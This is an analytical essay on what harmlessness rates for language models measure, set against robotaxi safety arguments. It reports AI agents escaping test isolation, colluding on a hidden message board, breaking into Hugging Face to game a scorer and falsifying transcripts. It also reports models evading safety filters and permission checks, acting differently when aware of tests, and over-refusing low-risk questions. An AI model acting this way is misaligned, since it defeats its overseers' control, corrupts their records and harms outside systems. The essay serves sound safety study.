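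Schwartz's correction makes the Pinto a better comparison for automated cars. He found that the Pinto's overall death rate was similar to those of other small cars, and lower than some. Its record was somewhat worse only in fatal fires after rear-end collisions. The overall rate would not have revealed this problem, while someone who looked only at the fires might have called the car a death trap. Schwartz rejected that label but did not deny that the fuel tank was a design problem.

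The memo also shows how much such calculations depend on the values people assign to harms. If Ford had valued each harm 2.8 times as highly, the improvement would have been worth its cost. Comparing injuries with injuries, as in the Waymo example, avoids putting a dollar value on a life, but it still requires a judgment about how many minor injuries are as bad as one death.

### Conditions for accepting a known failure

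Koopman proposes treating safety as a set of minimum requirements, borrowing the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing". A fleet must meet every requirement, and a high score on one can't make up for failing another. Once it meets them all, he sees no reason to insist on perfection.

This prevents a good average from hiding other problems, but his requirement that there be no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall is too strict for a fault under repair. Taken literally, it would have kept Waymo's whole fleet off the road in spring 2026 while the company developed a permanent fix for how its cars handle flooded roads, even though it had already restricted where the cars could go.

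The arguments above support a less absolute standard. An operator can defend keeping a known failure in service if:

1. evidence limits how often the failure occurs and how severe the harm could be;
2. no repair or restriction would prevent the harm at a lower cost;
3. no group of people is worse off overall without a strong justification;
4. the operator tells regulators and the people at risk about the failure;
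5. the operator has decided in advance what would make it stop.

The evidence for continuing to drive should establish an upper limit on the risk, not just a best guess. Waymo could use its driving logs to set a limit on how often its cars illegally pass stopped school buses, but the chance that a pass ends in a collision is harder to limit. By the rule of three, showing that this chance is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 passes without a collision, and nobody should collect that evidence around real children. The operator would have to use simulation and closed tracks instead, and restrict its cars if those tests couldn't establish the limit.

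The operator has to count harm to people outside the company and compare all the available remedies. It may be reasonable to tolerate a fault for a week while engineers test a repair, but it is not reasonable to tolerate one for a year because a detour would lengthen some trips. If a group ends up worse off, a large benefit to other people justifies this only if the operator also had no reasonable way to avoid the harm.

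Disclosing a known failure lets other people protect themselves. A school district that knows when robotaxis fail to stop can warn its bus drivers or move a bus stop. In a talk, Koopman (2024) listed openness about incidents and repairs among the ways companies can earn trust, and withholding information among the ways they can lose it.

Koopman also recommends that companies state their release criteria in advance. Companies should set their criteria for stopping in advance too, because a company that sets them after an incident can always decide that the incident was not bad enough. In November 2025, for example, Waymo could have promised to suspend driving near Austin's school buses if its cars passed three of them illegally within four weeks. If the repair had done nothing and violations had continued at the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, the chance of reaching that limit in a given four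 weeks would have been 94%. If the repair had prevented 90% of violations, the chance would have been 2%. The violations on December 11, 13 and 19 would have triggered the suspension.

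## What do harmlessness rates for language models measure?

A harmlessness rate usually measures how well a language model handles a test set of harmful requests that its developer has collected or written, not how often the model does harm in use. Waymo publishes an average over all its driving, but not how often its cars fail when they meet a stopped school bus. Developers of language models do roughly the reverse, publishing something close to a conditional failure rate for harmful requests but seldom saying how often people make such requests.

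### How a developer produces the rate

A harmlessness rate is the share of a model's answers that a grader judges to follow a written policy. The developer assembles prompts that the model should decline or redirect, such as requests for help making a weapon, and runs the model on each one. The grader is often another language model, because people can't read so many answers quickly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report issued with the model, describes such a test. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, and an answer passes if it does not facilitate the harm that the user requested. Anthropic tested the bare model, which other companies can build into their products through a programming interface (API). It also tested the model on Claude.ai, its consumer service, where a system prompt gives the model standing instructions, some about safety,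 before the user's first message.

A model could score 100% on harmlessness by refusing everything, so Anthropic also reports how often the model refuses innocent requests on sensitive subjects. Fable 5.1 refused none through the API and 0.34% on Claude.ai.

### Single requests

These are the shares of answers to single harmful requests that failed Anthropic's test, for Fable 5.1 and three other recent Claude models:

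| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |

The system prompt removed 91% of Fable 5.1's failures and changed the ranking of the models. Through the API, Fable 5.1 failed more often than Opus 5, but on Claude.ai it failed only a third as often. A company that builds a service on the bare model can't assume it will get the 99.53% harmlessness rate of Claude.ai. Both columns also leave out the real-time filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds in production, so the service people use should be safer than either column suggests.

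Failure rates also differ between subjects, which the overall rate does not show. On child safety, Fable 5.1 failed 0.10% of the time through the API. Its overall rate differed from Opus 5's by 1.67 percentage points, and most of that gap came from prompts about illegal drugs. If the 16 areas had equal numbers of prompts, one area would have to be at least 13 points worse to account for half of the gap.

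Some of the failures in that area are debatable. In one case, the model declined to name the injection dose a user requested, then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says it grades strictly to see more kinds of failure, and that many of the flagged answers actively discouraged drug use. A drug counselor might consider some of them good.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, reports results on harder tests called "Production Benchmarks", which resemble difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, because those models were scoring too close to perfect on its older tests. Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across these evaluations. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The rates also can't be meaningfully compared with Anthropic's,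 because choosing harder prompts lowers a developer's score.

Google reports changes in rates instead of the rates themselves. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists a difference of 0.10 percentage points from Gemini 3.0 Pro on an automated test of text answers. A reader can't tell whether the model fails once in ten harmful requests or once in a thousand. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a newer model, has separate risk assessments for dangerous fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. These estimate how much the model could help an attacker, rather than how often it gives a bad answer.

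### Long conversations

People often approach a harmful request gradually, and a model that refuses a blunt question may answer the same question on the tenth message. To test for this, Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays the user. The conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

In the child safety tests, for example, Fable 5.1 passed 99.90% of single requests but only 84% of conversations through the API. On Claude.ai, it passed every conversation.

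A model that scores 100% on a small test could still have a considerable failure rate. Anthropic gives a margin of 6 percentage points around the 84%. If that is a 95% interval, the test had roughly 140 conversations, and a perfect score on that many would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. Anthropic's new test for influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens on social media, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. These 160 conversations provide less evidence than 160 independent trials would, because the ten in each scenario share a persona and aims.

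Anthropic's experts also read the transcripts. They found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was slightly more willing than an earlier model to speak as an extremist when the user described the request as a historical exercise. These details are more useful than the rate to someone trying to fix the model, because they show the circumstances in which it fails.

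OpenAI has a stricter measure for deliberate attacks. Its automated attackers talk to the model over many turns and adjust their approach to its answers. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of an attacker's attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that resists 99.9% of them would hold out against 1,000 only

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37%

of the time. For a determined attacker, this second figure is the relevant one.

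### Agent tasks

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code, browsing or sending messages. It may refuse at the end of a task after it has already sent a harmful message, so OpenAI grades the actions as well as the final response. It found that Astra was better than earlier models at recognizing harmful tasks and avoiding harmful actions. Anthropic found that its model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

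Agents can also fail when the user's request is harmless. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. In OpenAI's tests, its models before Astra resisted 96.23% of these attacks, and Astra resisted 99.79%. The failure rate fell by a factor of 18, but the agent would still follow about one in 480 malicious instructions.

### From a test score to harm in use

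To turn a test score into a number of harmful answers, one also needs to know how often harmful requests occur. If N is the number of conversations, h the share that contain a harmful request, and f the share of those requests that the model mishandles, then

harmful answers = N × h × f

Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to 3,000 test prompts. By the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be near 0.1%, or up to a million failures in a billion conversations. That limit applies only if every conversation contains a request like those in the test. If one in 100 does, the limit is 10,000 failures.

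Assuming again that one conversation in 100 contains a harmful request, Fable 5.1 would give 47,000 harmful answers per billion conversations at its Claude.ai rate and 533,000 at its API rate. Both numbers would be a hundred times lower if the share were one in 10,000. The uncertainty about h can therefore affect the estimate far more than the difference between a good test score and a very good one.

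Even a good estimate of h would not be enough, because f depends on which harmful requests people make. Test designers choose prompts to cover every policy area, to be difficult, or to resemble past attacks. Real users ask about some subjects far more than others, and their wording may be easier or harder for the model to handle than the test prompts. A developer would have to weight its test results by real use, as Waymo weights its human benchmark by where its cars drive.

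Grader errors matter most when real failures are rare. If ten of 10,000 answers are harmful, a grader that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless answers will report about 59 failures. The published failure rate would be 0.59%, nearly six times the true 0.1%, and most of the flagged answers would be harmless. A grader that missed half of the harmful answers and flagged nothing else would report half the true rate.

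The model may also recognize that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses what Anthropic found when it examined its models' internal activity during automated audits of their behavior. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a less restricted version of Anthropic's newest model, the evidence suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice the model made. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says little about how much this changed the models' behavior, or in which direction.

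If a model recognized 43% of harmful requests as tests and handled all of those perfectly, the test would record only 57% of the failures it should. The true failure rate would be about 1.75 times the measured rate (1 / 0.57). This error is modest compared with the uncertainty about h. It would be much larger if the model recognized nearly all the tests of one especially dangerous behavior, because the developer might then see no failures of that kind.

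Finally, harmful answers lead to injury less directly than crashes do. Many people who get a harmful answer will do nothing with it, or could have found the same information elsewhere. Answers that look harmless can also contribute to harm. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software vulnerabilities. It never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, the testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as explaining a type of vulnerability or writing a small utility. In four of those sessions, they got a working attack with a less capable model supplying the critical steps.

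A grader reading those answers one at a time would have had no reason to fail them, so no score for single answers can detect this kind of misuse. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, which makes the example less alarming than it sounds.

### Measurements from real traffic

Developers can also measure what happens in actual conversations. The best-known figures are from October 2025, when OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated how many users showed signs of a mental health emergency or of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. It also estimated how far an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced answers that did not fully comply with its guidelines, both on difficult test conversations and in real traffic. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

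| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of users | Test answers that failed, before and after | Reduction in the test | Estimated reduction in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 23%, then 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 73%, then 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, then 3% | 94% | 80% |

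The first two columns of numbers are estimates of h, which system cards usually leave out, and they show how a tiny share of users can be a very large number of people. The estimates do not establish that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people would have been in the same state without it.

Outsiders cannot calculate how many bad answers the model gave before or after the update, because OpenAI reported only the relative reduction for real traffic. Multiplying the 1.2 million users who showed signs of suicidal planning by the 9% failure rate gives 108,000, but this is not a sound estimate of how many of them got a bad answer each week. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, and the model presumably did better in ordinary ones. OpenAI also counted any answer that did not fully comply as a failure, so a failure could be fairly minor.

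The last two columns provide a rare check on whether test results carry over to real use. The two columns nearly agree for suicidal planning. For psychosis and emotional reliance, failures fell much more in the test than in real use. The test correctly showed that the update helped, but it did not reliably measure how much.

Estimates from user traffic also contain errors. OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably. If its detection method wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. What counts as a good response is also partly a matter of opinion. Clinicians who graded the model's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

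Some figures that developers have published since then measure other things. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate comes from real use, but it includes harmless requests that the safeguards caught by mistake and excludes harmful ones that they missed. It is therefore evidence of how often the safeguards interrupt people, but provides little information about how often the model does harm.

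Anthropic also monitors its staff's use of its models. It found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or started other agents with permission checks disabled. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. A completion is a single output by the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in one task. If each task took 200 completions and each problem occurred in a different task, a rate just under 0.01% per completion could mean a problem in nearly 2% of tasks.

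OpenAI has tried a method between a test and live monitoring. It ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Realistic tasks make the comparison more relevant to everyday work than hand-written traps would. But OpenAI's employees may use the agent differently from its customers, and a failure that occurs once in a million tasks would probably not appear among 54,000.

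### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Developers can't find every important failure by running more prompts. If a kind of failure occurs once in a billion answers, they would have to generate and grade about ten billion answers to see it ten times. Researchers have proposed two ways around this problem.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, tested methods for estimating how likely a small model was to produce a particular token (a word or word fragment) on random inputs from a precisely defined distribution. They ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, and chose target tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.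 With so few runs, ordinary sampling would usually find no examples of even the most common targets.

One group of methods, called importance sampling, searches for inputs that are likely to produce the rare token, then corrects for having searched. If p(x) is the probability of an input x in the original distribution, and q(x) its probability in the search, each success counts as

p(x) / q(x)

of a success. An input that the search makes 1,000 times more common therefore counts as one-thousandth. The average over all the inputs tried is an estimate of the original probability.

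The other group, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the internal scores from which the model chooses its next token. It then fits a probability distribution to those scores and calculates how often the rare token would score highest, so it can estimate the rate without finding a single example. This is like estimating the chance of a record flood from many years of ordinary river levels.

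Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But the models had at most four layers, far fewer than a commercial model, and the "failure" was a single token. A harmful answer is usually a long text that requires judgment to recognize, and nobody can write down the exact distribution of what users will type. Importance sampling also relies on finding the inputs that cause the failure. If a model misbehaved only after a secret password, the search might never find the password, and the estimate would then be far too low.

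Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, worked with larger models and more realistic requests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model's answers vary, so the same request may produce a harmful answer one time and a refusal the next. The paper calls the chance that a request produces the harmful behavior its elicitation probability. Even a test that records only refusals can contain useful information, because some requests were more likely to produce harm than others. If the harmful behavior is producing a specific text, researchers can calculate this probability directly from the model, even when it is far too small for the text to appear in the test.

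The method looks at the requests with the highest elicitation probabilities and uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. If Q is the elicitation probability of a request, the researchers transform it into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln Q)

and find that, among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit the line to the test and extend it to the number of requests expected in deployment.

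An invented example with only two points shows how this works. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁹ and the highest is 10⁻⁶. Going from the riskiest 1 in 100 to the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has divided the exponent by 1.5. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in requests divides it by 1.5 again:

| Number of requests | Highest expected elicitation probability |
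|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶, or one in a million |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about one in 470 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about one in 60 |

The test would almost certainly have shown no failures, but the forecast is that at least one in a million users would send a request with about a 1 in 60 chance of producing a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviors that included giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. They predicted results for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had used to fit the line. For dangerous chemical information, 86% of their forecasts of the riskiest request's elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is imprecise compared with a crash rate, but useful to a developer whose only other result is zero failures.

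Small errors in the fitted line grow as it extends. If the tenth-highest probability in the example had been 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁹, the forecast for a million requests would fall from about 1 in 60 to 1 in 340. Extrapolating from a test of 1,000 requests to a billion would span six orders of magnitude, twice as many as the researchers checked.

The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as those in deployment. A forecast based on requests the developer wrote therefore applies only to more requests of the same kind. A sample of real traffic would be a better basis, but it would become outdated if users found and shared a new way to make the model fail.

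## Can harmlessness rates justify rare but severe failures?

A high harmlessness rate can help justify failures that happen often enough to measure and do limited harm each time, but not a rare failure that could be catastrophic. One such failure can do more harm than all the ordinary ones combined while barely changing the rate. The argument for robotaxis also relies on facts about driving that have no close equivalent for language models, starting with the human benchmark.

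### What to compare a chatbot with

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because both do the same job. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain might otherwise have called a doctor, searched the web or done nothing, and each has a different risk.

OpenAI has in effect judged ChatGPT against web search. When Florida's attorney general investigated ChatGPT's role in a shooting at Florida State University, the company replied that the chatbot had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged harm, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The comparison is reasonable for a single fact but weaker for a long conversation, because a search engine doesn't discuss a user's plans.

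Researchers can build a benchmark for one task at a time. In a randomized trial, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what to do. Some used a chatbot, and the rest used whatever they would normally use. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but the people using them did so less than 35% of the time, no better than those without a chatbot.

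The Florida Attorney General's Office cites this trial in its June 2026 complaint against OpenAI as evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous. Overall, the trial showed no benefit rather than added harm, which is a weaker finding than the complaint suggests. It also showed that a model's test score can differ greatly from the results people get when they use it.

### Answers, conversations and users

Language models have no obvious counterpart to the mile either. Suppose a million people each have 100 conversations with a chatbot, with 20 answers in each, and 1,000 of those people get one dangerous answer each. The failure rate is one in 2 million answers, one in 100,000 conversations or one in 1,000 users. All three rates describe the same harm, but the rate per answer sounds far more reassuring than the rate per user.

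A robotaxi company could also choose whether to report crashes per mile or per trip, but the choice matters less because the company can compare its rate with human drivers' rate in the same unit. A harmlessness rate usually has no such benchmark, so the choice of unit largely determines how safe the model appears.

### The suits over suicide and delusion

Eight US states sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14, 2026, under consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT encourages paranoia, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*). The states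 still have to prove these claims.

Florida's complaint describes the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. It alleges that the chatbot encouraged him and helped him plan his death. His parents had already sued OpenAI in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT did not cause his death, that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. OpenAI also said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents' complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context.

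The 100 referrals are evidence that the safeguards often worked, and they would also raise a harmlessness rate. A chatbot that gave someone 100 good answers and five dangerous ones would have a harmlessness rate of about 95%, but the five might still do serious harm. As in the Benavides trial over Tesla's Autopilot, the court has to decide what contributed to one death, and it can't do that by counting good answers.

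OpenAI's reply to the eight states included averages too. It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. A few could still be using it very heavily. If 99% of teenagers spent 12 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 1% spent five hours, the average would be

0.99 × 12 + 0.01 × 300 = 14.9 minutes

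The teenagers most at risk may be in that 1%. Florida's complaint cites a four-week MIT Media Lab study in which people who spent more time on ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But this may be because lonely people use it more.

OpenAI also told the states that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That is true, but it does not distinguish unforeseen mistakes from known ones, and OpenAI knew about this kind of failure. In August 2025 it wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That October it published its own test results, which showed that its model had often failed in difficult conversations about suicide before an update. In December, state attorneys general warned OpenAI and twelve other companies about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions, in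 a letter posted on the Iowa Attorney General's website.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. According to an OpenAI update, the company has also worked on tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Unlike scores on single answers, these tests measure the known weakness directly.

Benefits to other users may help OpenAI defend against Florida's claim of unfair practices. Under US consumer law, a practice is generally unfair if it causes harm that is substantial, not reasonably avoidable by consumers, and not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Florida alleges all three. Benefits are less relevant to the deception claim, because a company that calls a product safe for teenagers while knowing of a serious exception may mislead parents even if most teenagers come to no harm.

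Outsiders cannot count these cases the way they count crashes. A serious crash leaves wreckage and usually a police report. Conversations are private, and any harm may come days later, with nothing to connect it to the conversation. OpenAI's published estimates cover warning signs in conversations and the quality of answers, not injuries or deaths. The harm to users could be larger or smaller than the lawsuits suggest, and a harmlessness rate does not help determine which.

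### How severity changes the result

Road crashes vary in severity within fairly narrow limits. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a minor injury at 0.3% of the value of preventing a death, so one death counts as much as about 330 minor injuries. Few crashes kill more than a handful of people. A language model's failures can vary much more widely, from a rude answer to help with an attack that kills thousands.

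Take two imaginary failures, on a scale where a minor injury has a severity of 1:

| | Common failure | Rare failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per answer | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Severity | 1 | 10 million |
| Expected harm per answer | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Expected failures in a billion answers | 100,000 | 1 |
| Expected harm in a billion answers | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Reduction in the harmlessness rate | 0.01 percentage points | 0.0000001 percentage points |

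The rare failure is about as severe as 30,000 deaths and adds a hundred times as much expected harm as the common one. But it would lower a harmlessness rate of 99.99% only to 99.9899999%, and rounding would hide the difference.

Engineers who tried to raise the rate would also focus on the wrong problem. Halving the common failure would raise the rate to 99.995% but reduce total expected harm by only 0.5%, while halving the rare failure would reduce expected harm by almost half without changing the published rate.

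A developer could weight each failure by its severity, but this helps only if the record includes the rare failures. If a rare failure occurs on average once in a billion answers, a record of a billion answers would have a 37% chance of containing none. The recorded harm would then be 100,000 units, about 1% of the expected total. By the rule of three, a developer would need 3 billion answers without the failure to show that it occurs less than once in a billion.

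A good objection to this kind of arithmetic is that anyone can imagine a disaster with a tiny probability and enormous severity, and a developer that gave weight to every one could never release anything. The objection is much weaker for a known failure, because somebody has already seen the model fail or worked out how it could, and can estimate the probability from that evidence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

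In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test measured hacking ability, so OpenAI ran it without some of its usual safeguards. The agents looked for ways to cheat, got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and entered systems at both companies, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI reported in a longer technical account that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

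METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had used an unauthorized message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

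These counts are approximate. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze over a thousand very long transcripts.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. Agents began leaving one another messages in May, and by May 26 some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviors at about that time. On June 27 a security alert led staff to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage in the service hosting the board, and the next day responders found that agents had taken control of that service. OpenAI blocked the routes it had identified and resumed hacking tests on July 7. Agents regained internet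 access a day later.

OpenAI did not know that its agents would attack Hugging Face, but some of its staff knew that agents were communicating and escaping their restrictions. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not understood the message board's significance. In an August letter, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and other states criticized OpenAI for failing to confirm that its isolated environment was actually isolated. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. It has not cited its agents' average behavior in its defense.

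An average over all the agents would still have looked good. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Even if there were only 20,000, 96.5% took no part in the attack. A harmlessness rate for ChatGPT would leave out the incident, because it happened in internal testing and mainly involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The harm was modest, but it is hard to say what would have limited it. A car's weight and speed limit the damage from one crash, whereas the damage these agents could do depended on which systems they could enter. They were trying to get a better test score, but other agents with the same access could have had a more destructive aim. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and one of the investigators wrote in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one people get.

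Ordinary safeguards also seem to make a large difference. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This is good evidence about the deployed product, but the first test showed that a company may not use those safeguards everywhere it runs a model.

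### Failures that spread

The 700 agents did not fail independently, because the agents shared what they found and influenced one another's decisions. One stopped because the attack seemed unauthorized, then resumed when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Some refused to take part. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 100 chance of joining an attack, about 12 would have joined, and a total near 700 would have been practically impossible.

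Human users spread failures too. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a request that gets a dangerous answer half the time, so a billion conversations would produce 500 such answers. If somebody posts the wording online and 100,000 people each use it once, the same unchanged model would give another 50,000 dangerous answers, a hundred times the original number.

A company also needs a reliable record of its failures. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI was also late to detect the intrusion, connecting it with its own agents only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI's existing monitors of its models' reasoning did not run on these tests. The company says the system it was using by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it had improved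 its monitoring with hindsight from its investigation.

According to The Decoder, METR has since urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. That would give outsiders something closer to NHTSA's crash reports, though it still would not reveal incidents that a company failed to notice.

### The case for accepting some harm

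Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). He also mentioned people's freedom to make their own choices. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted him when she announced her suit and said that she and her colleagues refused to accept it.

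Altman is right that some bad outcomes have to be accepted. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for work, study and advice, and the attorneys general who wrote to the companies in December 2025 agreed that the technology could change the world for the better. A model that never gave a harmful answer would probably have to withhold many useful ones.

Refusals can hurt people in a crisis. In a RAND study reported by Fortune (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude questions about suicide that clinicians had rated by how risky they were to answer. ChatGPT and Claude did not directly answer the riskiest questions but were inconsistent on medium-risk ones, while Gemini often declined even low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics. The researchers concluded that all three needed "further refinement", which for Gemini partly meant answering more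 questions.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning. If a stricter filter wrongly cut off 1% of them, that would be 12,000 people a week, some with nobody else to talk to.

There is some evidence that chatbots help such people, but it is limited. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 of them volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to either a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms among users with depression had fallen by 51% on average, more than among those who waited. But researchers built Therabot for treatment and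 supervised its use, so the result is weak evidence about ChatGPT or people in immediate danger.

Better evidence is possible. Suppose that 0.5% of a high-risk group would die by suicide within a year, and that a better chatbot would reduce this by a fifth, to 0.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need

7.85 × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.004 × 0.996) / 0.001² ≈ 70,000 people

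in each of two groups, where 7.85 is the square of the sum of the two z values, 1.96 and 0.842. Few clinical trials are that large, but ChatGPT has far more users than that at risk. Researchers would need their consent and access to health records, and they could not ethically give one group a chatbot that they believed to be worse.

In this respect, the failures in the suicide cases are closer to car crashes than to the break-in. Each death is a terrible but limited harm, and the conversations are common enough to study. A developer that showed that its chatbot reduced deaths would have a serious argument for keeping the service running. It would still have to fix the dangerous answers it knew about, for the same reasons as a robotaxi operator.

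Another argument for tolerating imperfect models is that gradual release lets developers learn from real use. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it within days after users noticed. But OpenAI's account of the episode also shows that good average results can miss a problem. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the tests and a trial with users looked good. It later called this the wrong decision.

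A small release works well for finding common faults. If a company tries an update on a million conversations a day, a fault that affects one in 10,000 will show up about 100 times on the first day. A fault that affects one in a billion would take nearly three years, on average, to appear. Limiting the number of users also does little to limit the harm if a single failure could be catastrophic, and at Hugging Face the damage came before any release.

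The argument for acceptance therefore applies to failures such as wrong facts, unnecessary refusals and clumsy advice, which a developer can count, compare with the alternatives and reduce over time, but not to a failure whose worst outcome nobody can estimate.

### Thresholds for severe harm

Leading developers handle the most dangerous capabilities under separate policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm has "High" capability and needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release. A model that could create new routes has "Critical" capability and needs such safeguards during development too.

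Anthropic used almost the same figures, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The 2025 version required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework names "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

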